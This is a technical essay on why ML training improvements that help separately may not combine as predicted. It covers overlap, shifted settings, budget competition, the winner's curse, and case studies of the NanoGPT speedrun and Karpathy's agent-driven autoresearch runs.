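Each technique may compensate when the other is removed, as with the two cures for overestimation. More precise arithmetic makes the ratio more accurate, and CISPO is less sensitive than DAPO to the limit developers place on that ratio. Khatri and colleagues also say that the precision fix brings large gains with losses like DAPO's. Removing both techniques from ScaleRL would test this explanation, but they changed only one at a time in their removal tests.

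Run length is another possible reason for the contrast. The addition tests lasted about 4,000 GPU-hours, partly because the baseline became unstable after about 3,500, so their ceilings are extrapolations from short runs. The removal tests lasted 16,000 GPU-hours. Some of the apparent rise in the ceiling may have been a gain in stability, since the two couldn't be told apart in the short runs.

CISPO still made ScaleRL more efficient. With the same ceiling imposed on all the runs, B was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO's loss. If the halfway point M were the same for both, the recipe with DAPO's loss would need about 16% more computation to achieve 90% of its possible improvement. CISPO's compute-equivalent gain would then be 1.16, although it had seemed to raise the ceiling itself. Khatri and colleagues say that the error in B is hard to estimate, so this figure is only a guide.

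"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" argues for keeping techniques that look redundant, because they may protect the recipe in other conditions. Its one good example is the precision fix, which made little difference to ScaleRL on the 8-billion-parameter model, but removing it from a larger model of a different design hurt performance. A team that had dropped the fix after the smaller test would have lost its benefit on the larger model.

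### Changes that seem to need each other

Rainbow also inspired a study of preference optimization, a related method that trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind the 2026 transformer audit, started with a standard algorithm, DPO, and added components separately and together. They measured how often another language model judged the trained model's answers better than a fixed set of reference answers.

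Three components remained in the final recipe. Length normalization stops long answers from counting for more in training. Reference mixing changes the baseline against which the algorithm measures improvement, and contextual scaling gives pairs different weights. The table shows win rates from two judges, corrected for answer length.

| Change to DPO | GPT-4 as judge (points) | Llama 3 as judge (points) |
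|---|---|---|
| Length normalization alone | +2.4 | +3.6 |
| Reference mixing alone | −1.7 | +2.9 |
| Contextual scaling alone | −0.7 | +2.3 |
| Sum of the three | 0.0 | +8.8 |
| Final recipe | +9.8 | +6.2 |

With GPT-4 as judge, the three separate effects cancel out, but the final recipe gained almost ten points. Removing contextual scaling from it lost 3.1 points, even though adding contextual scaling alone had seemed slightly harmful. A team that discarded every change that failed alone would have missed most of this gain. With Llama 3 as judge, the same models achieved 70% of the predicted gain, which is an ordinary shortfall. Whether these changes reinforce or weaken each other therefore depends on the judge.

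Some of the contrast may be noise, since the win rates under GPT-4 have standard errors of nearly 0.8 points. The final recipe also benefited from tuning that the separate tests lacked. Zhao, Winata and colleagues searched for better settings as they added each component, and they adjusted how the learning rate rises at the start of training. That adjustment alone added about one point with GPT-4 and one and a half with Llama 3.

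Rainbow is the stronger evidence that improvements can complement each other, because its gain was much larger and was measured by game scores. But its designers chose six extensions that addressed different problems, modified some to fit the others, and retuned the combined agent. Their success supports combining improvements in that way, but gives little reason to expect the same from changes that nobody has chosen or adapted to work together. Even among Rainbow's six extensions, two contributed little to the finished agent.

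## Why changes that help alone can fail together

Rainbow did about as well without double Q-learning, probably because another part of the agent already offset the overestimates that double Q-learning corrects. Besides overlapping in this way, one change can make the settings wrong for another, use up resources the other needs, or break something the other depends on. The combined gain can also fall short without any interaction between the changes, if noise exaggerated their separate gains. These causes look alike in a list of final losses, but they have different remedies.

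### Two repairs for one fault

Two changes overlap when they fix the same problem. For example, the scores that a transformer gives to earlier tokens can grow so large that nearly all the weight goes to one token, which can make training unstable. QK-Norm prevents this by rescaling the query and key vectors before the model compares them, and a cap prevents it by limiting the resulting scores. A recipe that already includes one of these methods therefore gains little from adding the other.

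For example, *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) retrained ResNet, a widely used image-recognition network from 2015, with newer methods. Several of these were forms of regularization, which makes it harder for a model to memorize its training data. One randomly distorts the training images, and another, label smoothing, trains the model to give slightly less confident answers. Weight decay is also a form of regularization. The table shows the percentage of held-out images that a 50-layer network classified correctly, averaged over two runs.

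| Other regularization | Weight decay 0.00004 | Weight decay 0.0001 | Benefit of stronger decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 79.7 | +1.0 |
| Distortion and label smoothing | 82.3 | 82.4 | +0.1 |
| Distortion, label smoothing and dropout | 82.7 | 82.2 | −0.5 |

Stronger weight decay added one point by itself, but almost nothing when the network was also trained with distorted images and label smoothing. Those two methods added 3.6 points at the weaker decay. The separate gains sum to 4.6 points, but all three together added 3.7, or 80% of that. Bello and colleagues cite evidence that distorting the images already shrinks the parameters, which makes some of the effect of weight decay redundant.

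Comparing the four recipes in the first two rows shows the interaction but not its cause. To test for overlap, a team can measure the fault itself, here by recording the size of the parameters in each recipe. If overlap is the cause, each change should shrink the parameters when used alone, and adding the second change to the first should shrink them much less than the second did alone. The team can also remove both changes at once, which should worsen results much more than removing either one.

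### Settings that no longer fit

Dropout lowered the 50-layer network's accuracy from 82.4% to 82.2% at the usual weight decay, but raised it from 82.3% to 82.7% at a weaker one. A team that tested dropout only at the usual setting would have rejected it. Bello and colleagues explain that too many forms of regularization restrain a model too much, so a team has to reduce weight decay as it adds other forms.

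The same pattern appeared when changes were added one at a time to a 200-layer network. Dropout lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 80.7%, and then a lower weight decay raised it to 82.2%. The size of that gain is uncertain, because in a separate comparison of 200-layer networks on different held-out images, lowering the decay with all the regularization in place gained only 0.2 points. The differences for the 50-layer network are small too, since 0.2 points is about 50 images out of roughly 25,000. But at both sizes, weaker decay hurt a network with no other regularization and helped one with a lot.

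Learning rate and weight decay depend on each other even more directly. In the optimizers that Sengupta used, weight decay shrinks each affected parameter at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. In preliminary runs, Muon worked best with a peak learning rate of 0.016, eight times the best rate for AdamW, the standard optimizer. Sengupta therefore divided the weight decay by eight, which kept the product of the two at 0.0002.

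At that value, weight decay alone would halve a parameter in about 3,500 steps, which is most of the 4,577-step run. If Sengupta had raised the learning rate without changing the weight decay, the halving time would have fallen to about 430 steps. The experiment would then have compared weak and strong weight decay as well as the optimizers.

To check whether a change has shifted the best value of a setting, a team can try several values with and without the change and compare the best result from each. If the interaction disappears, the settings caused it. It may only shrink, as in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. When 15% of the input tokens were random, also training on reversed text raised loss from 3.841 to 3.887. With 5% random tokens, reversed text lowered loss from 3.912 to 3.877, which was still worse than the 3.841 from 15%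 random tokens alone.

### Competition for a fixed budget

Changes can also draw on the same limited supply of parameters, memory or running time. In Sengupta's experiment, the attention gate that helped alone but not on average adds 512 × 512, or 262,144, parameters to each attention layer. To offset them, Sengupta narrowed another part of the layer, the feed-forward network, from 1,408 units to 1,240. Each unit uses 3 × 512 parameters, so the cut removes 258,048, almost as many as the gate adds. The experiment therefore tests whether a gate is a better use of those parameters than a wider feed-forward network. The answer could change if another addition makes the feed-forward network more useful.

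Two changes may each fit in a chip's memory separately but not together. Suppose the chip has 80 gigabytes, the baseline uses 60, and each change adds 12. Either change alone brings the total to 72, but both bring it to 84. The team then has to process the text in smaller pieces or discard and recalculate intermediate results, and either can slow training.

A slowdown doesn't always cause an interaction. If a change cuts the number of training steps by 20% but makes each step 10% slower, training takes 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of the original time, a gain of 1.14. With two such changes, it takes 0.88 × 0.88 of the original time, a gain of 1.29, which is the product of the separate gains. But a team that compares recipes after the same number of tokens, as Sengupta did, will miss the slowdown and predict a combined gain of 1.56.

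A team can test for a budget problem by relaxing the budget. For the gate, this would mean adding it without narrowing the feed-forward network, which Sengupta did not try. If the gate then helped in recipes where it had failed, competition for parameters would be the likely cause of the earlier failures. The team would still have to decide whether the improvement justified the larger model.

### Direct conflict

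One change can break an assumption that another relies on. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions*, an article about testing web products, gives the example of an advertisement. Red text might work well on a grey background, and a red background might work well behind black text, but red text on a red background is unreadable.

Random tokens and offset prediction, the pair that kept only 6% of its predicted gain, may conflict in a similar way. If predicting a more distant token requires reliable nearby text, more corruption should do more harm. A series of runs in the augmentation study fits this explanation, though it used a milder version of offset prediction (at most two places ahead) and hid tokens instead of replacing them. Loss rose from 3.890 with no hidden tokens to 3.937 with 5% hidden and 4.004 with 15%. Varying the strength of one change is a useful test for direct conflict, but shifted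 settings can produce the same pattern. To tell the two causes apart, a team could corrupt only text far from the position where the model makes its prediction. If the conflict comes from corrupting nearby text, most of the harm should disappear.

Conflicts can also involve fast code written for a particular chip or model size. During development, Sengupta found that a piece of code for rescaling signals let the model use information from the next token, which it was supposed to predict. This produced a very low, invalid loss, but only at a particular width, so tests on narrower models had missed it. An error like this could make a team think that two changes reinforced each other, when one of them had only changed the width and exposed the bug. Sengupta caught it by altering later tokens at the model's actual width and checking whether earlier outputs changed.

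Sengupta found another failure in the code that chooses among the small expert networks. Its gradient calculation divided by the square of a sum of scores. If that sum is 10^−25, its square is 10^−50, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the calculation divides by zero. Rewriting the formula in an algebraically equivalent form solved the problem. If another change had pushed the scores that low, that change and the expert networks would have seemed incompatible, even though only the code was at fault.

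### How selection inflates gains

Suppose a team tests 700 useless changes once each and keeps those that beat the baseline by at least two standard deviations. Each change has a 2.3% chance of passing, so about 16 will pass. The team will then predict a large combined gain, because each change it kept had a measured gain of at least two standard deviations. This is an example of the *winner's curse*, in which choosing the best results from noisy tests also selects for luck.

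Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner’s Curse*, a paper from Amazon, gives the average overstatement for a change that passes:

τ × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (k − Δ)/τ

Here Δ is the true gain, τ is the standard deviation of the measurement, and k is the threshold for acceptance. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the proportion of the area under the curve to the left of z. For a useless change and a threshold of 2τ, z is 2 and the formula gives 0.0540/0.0228 = 2.37 standard deviations. The 16 winners therefore appear to gain about 38 standard deviations in total, but their true combined gain is zero.

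This effect can be large. The standard deviation of a single run in Sengupta's setup was 0.0036 nats, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.0051. If each change had its own baseline run, the 16 useless changes would have a predicted combined gain of about 0.19 nats, compared with the 0.219 nats by which Sengupta's five changes together lowered loss.

Selection exaggerates real gains too. The next table applies the formula to changes of different sizes, with gains expressed in standard deviations of the measurement. The last column shows the share retained if the changes combine perfectly.

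| True gain | Chance of passing | Average measured gain if it passes | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2.37 | 0% |
| 1 | 16% | 2.53 | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.80 | 71% |
| 3 | 84% | 3.29 | 91% |
| 4 | 98% | 4.06 | 99% |

A team whose real improvements are about twice the noise would see a 29% shortfall even if the changes didn't interact. But selection can't explain much of a shortfall when the gains are many times larger than the noise, as with Sengupta's experts and Muon.

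Testing more ideas doesn't reduce the bias, but making each experiment larger does, as *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, a Netflix paper by Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), points out. Its solution is to choose the winner with one part of the data and measure the gain with the other. The equivalent for model training is to select a change using one set of seeds and estimate its gain with new ones. The 16 useless winners would then have an average gain of about zero, provided the team counted all the new results, including the disappointing ones.

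When repeating every test is impractical, a statistical correction can help. Kessler's correction assumes that the spread of true gains is known or estimated from past tests. If true gains have an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of τ, the corrected gain is the measured gain multiplied by σ²/(σ² + τ²). If σ is half of τ, the multiplier is 0.2, so a measured gain of 2.5 standard deviations becomes 0.5.

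*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of correction on 167 product experiments at Meta, each of which the company had repeated on a new sample. Shrinking every result by the same rule predicted the repeats with 12% less error than the original measurements did. A version that shrank extreme results less reduced the error by 21%. The repeats were also noisy, so even perfect estimates of the true effects would not have predicted them exactly. A lab would need a good record of past tests, including failures, to estimate σ for its own changes.

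### Evidence from product experiments

Web companies face the same problem when they add up the benefits of many changes to a product. They usually test each change by showing it to a random group of users and comparing them with users who see the old version. GrowthBook, which makes software for product experiments, points out that seasons and outside events also affect a product's figures, so their overall trend can't be used to measure what the changes achieved together. To measure that, a company can withhold all the new changes from a holdout group of users for several months. Etsy, the online marketplace, runs such experiments throughout a quarter because its ordinary tests overestimate the benefits of the changes it selects.

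The overestimate can be large. For Amazon's 2023 tests, Kessler estimated that the true total was 41% of the simple sum, ranging from about 20% to 58% across product groups. This estimate comes from a statistical correction that assumes the changes did not interact, not from measuring the changes together.

Microsoft looked directly for interactions between tests in four products, each running hundreds of tests at once on millions of users. Two tests interact if the effect of one depends on which version of the other a user saw. Microsoft detected no interactions in three products. In the fourth, it found them in about one in 50,000 combinations of test pair and measured outcome, and none of them turned a clear benefit into a clear harm. Microsoft acknowledges that its method could have missed small interactions, such as a gain of 10% becoming 11%.

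Eppo, another company that makes experimentation software, also considers interactions rare and says the winner's curse may be the strongest reason for such gaps. It adds that users may respond to a new feature because it is new, then lose interest. Comparing users with a holdout group kept for several months captures some of that decline. This alone could make the measured total smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

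Even very large tests can be too noisy to show whether gains add up. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse* (2026) reports eight tests of popular design ideas, such as rounded buttons, with a median of 2.4 million users per test. The tests still could not measure effects on revenue or purchases precisely enough within a practical time. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a series of tests of a programming assistant but does not multiply their gains to predict a total, because the tests used different baselines, users and lengths of time.

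These results suggest that sums of separate gains can be far too high even where interactions are rare. Choosing changes by their measured gains overstates those gains in model training too, but interactions are probably more common there. Two changes to a website often affect different pages or decisions, whereas changes to a training recipe all affect the same parameters. In Sengupta's experiment, six of ten pairs of changes had detectable interactions.

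### When one change makes another work

The same dependence can make a combination better than expected. When Bello and colleagues trained the 200-layer network for 350 passes through the images instead of 90, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.8% because the network had more time to memorize the images. Longer training helped only after they added regularization, so a team that accepted only changes with an immediate benefit would have rejected it.

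Their 50-layer network is a smaller example. Starting from the recipe with distorted images, label smoothing and the stronger weight decay, adding dropout lowered accuracy by 0.2 points and weakening the decay lowered it by 0.1, but doing both raised it by 0.3. If interactions among three or more changes are negligible, extra normalization in Sengupta's experiment lowered loss by about 0.031 in recipes with experts and by 0.008 in recipes without them.

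A stabilizing change may help more when it allows a higher learning rate. Suppose training diverges at the higher rate unless a team adds a change that keeps attention scores under control. At the old rate, where the scores were already safe, that change may seem useless. The benefit appears only when the team combines the two. The run with only the higher rate diverges and has no meaningful final loss, so the usual four-term formula can't measure the interaction.

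Separate tests therefore miss some good combinations and overestimate others. Testing every pair soon becomes impractical, since 100 candidate changes form 4,950 pairs. Researchers need some idea of how the changes work to choose which pairs to try. For example, if a change improves stability, they might test it at several learning rates.

### What retuning, repeated seeds and redesign can fix

| Cause | Most useful remedy | What the remedy can't recover |
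|---|---|---|
| Selection among noisy results | Repeat the chosen tests with new seeds | Gains that never existed |
| Shifted settings | Retune the combined recipe | Gains that need incompatible settings |
| Faulty or specialized code | Correct or rewrite the code | Speed, if the new code is slower |
| Conflict between methods | Weaken one, or apply them in different places or at different times | Gains that need both at full strength everywhere |
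| Shared budget | Find a cheaper version, or enlarge the budget | The other uses of those resources |
| Overlap | Keep the cheaper change | The duplicated gain |

Rerunning the recipes with new seeds is the natural first step, because it shows whether there is a shortfall to explain. But measuring an interaction takes four times as many runs as measuring a single gain to the same precision, because it compares four recipes instead of two and combines the noise from all of them. With a seed noise of 0.015 nats, as in Thomas's setup, measuring an interaction with a standard error of 0.01 nats would take nine runs of each recipe, or 36 in all.

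Retuning can require even more runs. If five changes each have one setting with three plausible values, tuning them separately takes 15 runs, but trying every combination takes 243. The search also reintroduces the winner's curse. Even if all 243 combinations were equally good, the best single run would beat the average by about 2.8 standard deviations, so the team should retest the winner with new seeds. The team should also tune the baseline to a comparable degree.

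Overlap is the clearest real limit, because a recipe can't benefit twice from repairing the same fault. A fixed budget is also a real limit, although more efficient code or larger chips can relax it. Some problems caused by shifted settings or conflicts between methods disappear with a better setting or design, but others remain because the two changes need incompatible things.

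## Public training records built one change at a time

Two public projects have each combined dozens of small changes into a much faster training recipe. They provide the strongest evidence that many small gains can accumulate. Both mainly added changes one at a time, testing each on top of those already accepted. The tests therefore show whether a change helps alongside the earlier ones, but not how much it would have helped the original baseline.

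### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contributors use eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors and must reach a loss of 3.28 nats per token on a fixed set of held-out web text. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2, which took 45 minutes to train. Contributors can change almost anything except the training and test text. Because results vary with the random seed, they must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the recipe's average loss meets the target.

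METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 training-speed records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of about 31. On average, each record was 4.6% faster than the previous one.

| Record | Main change | Minutes | Speedup over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 31.4 | 1.43 |
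| 3 | Muon optimizer | 24.9 | 1.26 |
| 5 | QK-Norm, ReLU² and two other changes | 15.2 | 1.47 |
| 9 | Extra connections between layers, a cap on the output scores, a new momentum schedule | 8.2 | 1.32 |
| 12 | FlexAttention (faster attention code), with much longer texts | 5.03 | 1.43 |
| 18 | Lower cap on the output scores | 3.40 | 1.05 |
| 21 | Smaller batches | 2.93 | 1.02 |

Each record was 4.6% faster than the previous one on average, but progress slowed sharply. The first 20 records each improved on the last by about 15%, and the other 57 by only about 1.3%. By early 2025, the recipe needed 0.73 billion tokens to reach the target, compared with 10 billion for Karpathy's model. It used about a fourteenth of the tokens and took a fifteenth of the time, so the chips were processing tokens only about 10% faster than at the start. Most of the gain up to then had come from learning more from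 each token. Faster code probably helped offset changes that made each training step slower.

The record has continued to fall. In May 2026, three Yale students cut it by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds after dozens of failed experiments (djdumpling, 2026). In June, an automated research system from the company Recursive lowered it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds (Wang, 2026), bringing the total speedup to about 35-fold. A newer competition, described in *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, has produced a larger speedup for models that make predictions from tables of data. Its contributors cut training time from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, a factor of 81.

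### Borrowed ideas and new ones

METR sorted the 77 records by the origin of their main idea, with help from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Ideas that contributors imported directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a combined factor of 6.7. Ideas they adapted substantially gave a factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented for the speedrun gave 1.6. On a log scale, imported ideas account for a little over half of the progress and invented ones for about a seventh. Muon was the only invention in the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions.

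METR also judged how deep each idea was. The "shallow" and "moderate" ideas, such as upgrading a software library or adapting a known method, together gave a factor of about 21. The remaining factor of about 1.5 came from deeper ideas, including Muon, which gave 1.26 when it first appeared. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a human, and METR rated none of those as deep. One of the agents, though, found a bug that people had missed for months, in which the compiled code was not using a setting for the attention window.

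These breakdowns depend on the order in which people added the ideas. Suppose changes A and B each cut training time by 20% alone, but by only 28% together. If A comes first, time falls from 100 to 80, and B then lowers it to 72, so A gets credit for a 20% cut and B for 10%. If B had come first, the credits would be reversed. Contributors imported many well-known methods early, when the recipe had the most faults to fix, so some of the credit for imported ideas may reflect when they were added.

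### What a chain of accepted changes can prove

Each record's speedup is measured against the previous record, so the speedups multiply to the total by definition, as with InstructGPT's two gains. The speedrun doesn't test the multiplicative view because nobody measured each change separately on the 45-minute recipe. The list of records would look the same whether those separate gains multiplied to 31, which would make the share retained 100%, or to 1,000, which would make it 50%.

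Some of the changes can't have a separate gain because they adjust something an earlier record added, and so can't be applied to a baseline without it. Record 18 lowered a cap that record 9 had introduced, and records 16 and 17 split and then thinned out a component that record 14 had added. Contributors were therefore doing some integration as they went, by retuning and simplifying earlier additions.

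*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, by a leading contributor, lists 16 changes from 2025 with estimated savings of 0.5 to 4 seconds each. The savings add up to 28 seconds, and the record fell by about 35 seconds over the same period. If each estimate measures what a change saved when it joined the recipe, this comparison doesn't test whether the gains are additive, because the estimates should add up to roughly the total even if the changes interfere strongly.

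The records also leave out failures. A contributor who finds that a promising change doesn't work with the current recipe usually has nothing to submit. The records therefore don't show how many changes helped on an older recipe but failed on a newer one, and we need that number to judge how common interference is. METR (2026), in a later analysis of AI's contribution to research, warns that reports of progress on optimization problems like this one are biased towards successes and hard to generalize from.

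At least 76 successive changes each made the recipe faster when combined with everything before them. If useful changes nearly always cancelled each other, contributors would have run out of improvements much sooner. The record did stay near three minutes for about the first half of 2025, but it then fell by 20% in three months.

Lucky results also inflate the total much less here than in a sum of separate results, because the 31-fold gain comes from comparing the first recipe directly with the last. A recipe might pass on a lucky set of runs when its true average loss is slightly above 3.28. But the next contributor has to meet the same target with new runs, and so has to make up for that luck while also setting a faster time. Luck therefore doesn't accumulate over the 76 tests, and only luck in the latest record inflates the total.

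### Accepted changes that stop helping

A change that helped when it was added to the recipe may no longer help after later additions. Evidence comes from a separate track of the speedrun that fixes the model and data and counts training steps instead of minutes. Contributors can change only the optimizer and related settings.

In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, and the better one reached the target in 2,930 steps. The company also had the agents remove components one at a time. A thorough round of pruning cut the best recipe's step count by about 20, because some accepted components were now making it worse. The agent also retuned some settings during that round, so pruning may not explain the whole gain. Prime Intellect notes that the agents tended to keep adding components and seldom tried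 removing any.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger test the company ran in August 2026. It gave 18 AI models the same starting recipe, which needed 3,290 steps to reach the target loss. The models had no internet access. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe with eight fixed seeds and beat the target loss by a safety margin. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps to 2,726.

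The strongest agents retested the whole recipe after each accepted change and removed whatever had stopped helping. One of them, Kimi K3, deleted two components that had produced its previous record, because a new normalization step had made them useless. Agents also returned to ideas they had rejected, and some of those now worked. When Claude Fable 5 could find no more single changes that helped, it began to test pairs of changes that made the recipe worse separately but better together, which accepting changes strictly one at a time would miss.

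In these cases, interactions occurred even though the record was steadily improving. It remains unclear how much of the possible gain the speedrun has lost to them, since the 20 steps from pruning were less than 1% of the run.

### Karpathy's autoresearch run

The second project is nanochat, a small codebase for training language models. Karpathy describes it in detail in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*. The project's main measure is how long eight H100s take to train a model that beats the largest GPT-2 on CORE, a score combining 22 benchmarks. In March 2026, in a project called autoresearch, Karpathy used an AI agent to improve the recipe. The agent edits the training code, runs a short experiment and keeps the edit only if the loss falls.

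The agent worked for about two days on a 12-layer model. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Karpathy then applied all of them to a 24-layer model. Nanochat also makes deeper models wider, so its layers together contain about eight times as many parameters as those of the smaller model. The time needed to beat GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a 1.12x speedup. If the 20 changes contributed equally, each gave a speedup of about 0.6%.

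Most of the changes corrected oversights. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* (Schmid, 2026) reports that the agent found the QK-Norm step lacked a multiplier, which left attention spread too thinly across earlier tokens. One set of parameters had no regularization, an attention window was too narrow, and several optimizer settings were poorly chosen. Because these faults were mostly in different parts of the recipe, the fixes were less likely to overlap.

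According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), Karpathy described the 20 changes as additive in a post on X. The project's own log, nanochat's *Leaderboard*, records one commit (a saved version of the code) containing all the changes, which Karpathy tested together on the 24-layer model. The log describes no separate tests of the changes against a common baseline. "Additive" therefore probably means that the changes continued to help as the agent stacked them, and that the full stack worked on the larger model. That result is useful, but it doesn't show what share of the changes' individual gains the full stack retained.

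### Why luck can't explain the larger model's speedup

The number of successes is weak evidence by itself. By the selection arithmetic in the previous section, about 16 of 700 useless changes would pass a two-standard-deviation test by chance, which is close to the 20 that the agent kept. If all 20 had passed by luck, however, their apparent gains should have disappeared in new runs on the larger model, because there is no reason to expect useless changes to make a different model train faster.

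Karpathy ran the old 24-layer recipe seven times. Its CORE scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268 and averaged 0.2571, just above GPT-2's 0.2565. Three of the seven runs scored below GPT-2. The new recipe averaged 0.2690 over five runs, even though it used 8% less training text per parameter. If scores vary as much with the new recipe as with the old one, the improvement of 0.0119 is almost four standard errors. CORE is also a better check than another loss measurement, because the agent had chosen its changes by their effect on loss.

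Loss also improved slightly, from 0.71854 to 0.71808 bits per byte (another unit for average prediction error). The CORE score would have allowed a shorter training run, but Karpathy kept the run long enough to match the old loss, so the 1.80-hour result was fairly conservative.

The test shows that the stack works as a whole, but not that all 20 changes contribute. Five changes worth 2.3% each and 15 that did nothing would have produced the same speedup. Removing the changes one at a time from the 24-layer recipe would help to distinguish these cases, but a gain of 0.6% per change is so small that each test would need many repeats.

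The 680 or so rejected changes are also hard to interpret, because some were presumably useless from the start, and others might have helped on the original recipe but not after the agent had accepted a competing change. To find out how many gains were lost to interference, Karpathy would have to retest the rejected changes on the original recipe.

### Moving changes between the two projects

Karpathy reported in a comment on the technology forum Hacker News that a second round of autoresearch cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65. This time he told the agent to look for ideas in the speedrun's code. The agent produced more tuning and two architectural changes that the speedrun had adopted in 2025. The smear gate lets each token take in some information from the token before it. Just before the model makes a prediction, backout lets it subtract part of what its earlier layers contributed.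 Both changes helped in nanochat, so these two gains transferred to another codebase.

Karpathy adapted most of nanochat's optimizations from the speedrun, including versions of Muon, QK-Norm and the cap on output scores. But Karpathy says that some of the speedrun's changes did not work in nanochat, and that other people had reported nanochat changes failing in the speedrun. Karpathy does not say how many changes failed, so the proportion that transfers is unknown.

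The projects differ enough that a real gain in one can disappear in the other. The speedrun trains a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss, while nanochat trains a much larger one to a benchmark score. Since March 2026, they have also trained on different text. They accept changes for different reasons, too. Nanochat rejects additions that complicate the code too much or suit only one model size, while the speedrun accepts almost anything that saves time on its particular hardware. In 2025, a contributor cut about 1.5 seconds from the speedrun by slightly changing the number of certain adjustable values from 64. This probably helped because of how the chips read memory, although the contributor wasn't sure. There is little reason to expect a similar gain on another model.

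A failed transfer is also weaker evidence against an idea than it seems. Karpathy put no more than moderate effort into the ideas that failed, and says it is nearly impossible to rule one out. For example, he had tried several replacements for nanochat's training dataset, all with poor results, before another contributor suggested ClimbMix. Switching to it was the main change in a record that cut training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a much larger gain than the agent's 20 changes produced together.

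In June 2026, Recursive's system set the best results on both nanochat and the speedrun, according to *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* (CLS, 2026). This shows that one search method can improve both recipes, even if it finds different changes for each.

Jordan tested whether the speedrun's gains would transfer together to a larger model by scaling the October 2024 recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters. The larger model matched GPT-2 of that size on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and cost about 2.5 times less to train than Karpathy's earlier version. By then, the speedrun had made training the 124-million-parameter model 3.4 to 3.8 times faster. On a log scale, about 70% of the gain carried over, although the comparison is inexact because the 2.5 refers to the cost of reaching a benchmark score, while the 3.4 to 3.8 refers to the time needed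 to reach a given loss.

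## Whether gains found on small models hold on large ones

Labs depend on gains carrying over to larger models, as most of the speedrun's gain did in Jordan's test. Researchers working in parallel test their changes on small models, because small runs are quick and cheap, and the lab then combines the changes in a single large run. The lab's prediction for that run can be wrong because the gains interfere with each other, or because they combine well on small models but grow or shrink on the large one.

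*Scale-invariant* (or compute-independent) gains stay the same as training computation grows, while *scale-dependent* gains rise or fall. Suppose a team tests two changes at a thousandth of full scale. Change A has a gain of 1.3 at every scale. Change B has a gain of 1.1 in the test, but its gain grows by 20% with each tenfold increase in computation, so at full scale it is 1.1 × 1.2³, or about 1.9. The test therefore ranks the two changes in the wrong order. Multiplying the gains measured in the test gives a combined gain of 1.43, but at full scale the combined gain would be about 2.47, even if the changes don't interact.

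### An advantage that grows with computation

Gundlach and colleagues measured both kinds of gain on models with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. For each architecture, they found the lowest loss reached at each amount of computation and fitted a curve in which reducible loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −α. A larger α means loss falls faster as computation grows.

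| Architecture | α | Cut in reducible loss from ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 19.3% |
| Early ("Retro") transformer | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14.3% |

The small difference between the exponents matters a great deal when computation grows by large factors. If a developer trains a modern transformer with ten times as much computation, the developer of an LSTM would need 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times as much to achieve the same proportional cut in loss. The transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore grows by a factor of 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the transformer's computation.

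This explains why the gain in the joint test rises from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4.

The difference in exponents between the early and modern transformers is much smaller. The gain grows by only 11% per tenfold increase in computation, and Gundlach and colleagues treat it as scale-invariant. They also found little difference in exponent between AdamW and an older optimizer, SGD. Growth of 11% per tenfold increase is hard to see over the range they tested, but if it continued, the gain would double over seven tenfold increases.

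### Extrapolating to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023 and roughly five orders of magnitude beyond their experiments. They estimated a 3,360-fold total efficiency gain over the LSTM. Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and dividing computation better between model size and data accounts for a factor of 3.7. Together they give a factor of about 1,300, which is 88% of the total gain on a log scale.

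The second change corrected an influential 2020 recommendation, by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, to spend most extra computation on larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that training data should grow as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this correction from published formulas, without training models to measure it. The calculated gain is almost nothing at 10¹⁹ operations, a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰, and a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget. A team that tested the correction at the smallest of these scales would have seen no reason to adopt it. The historical estimate also assumes that developers followed the first recommendation and then the second, but for many models, nobody knows whether they did.

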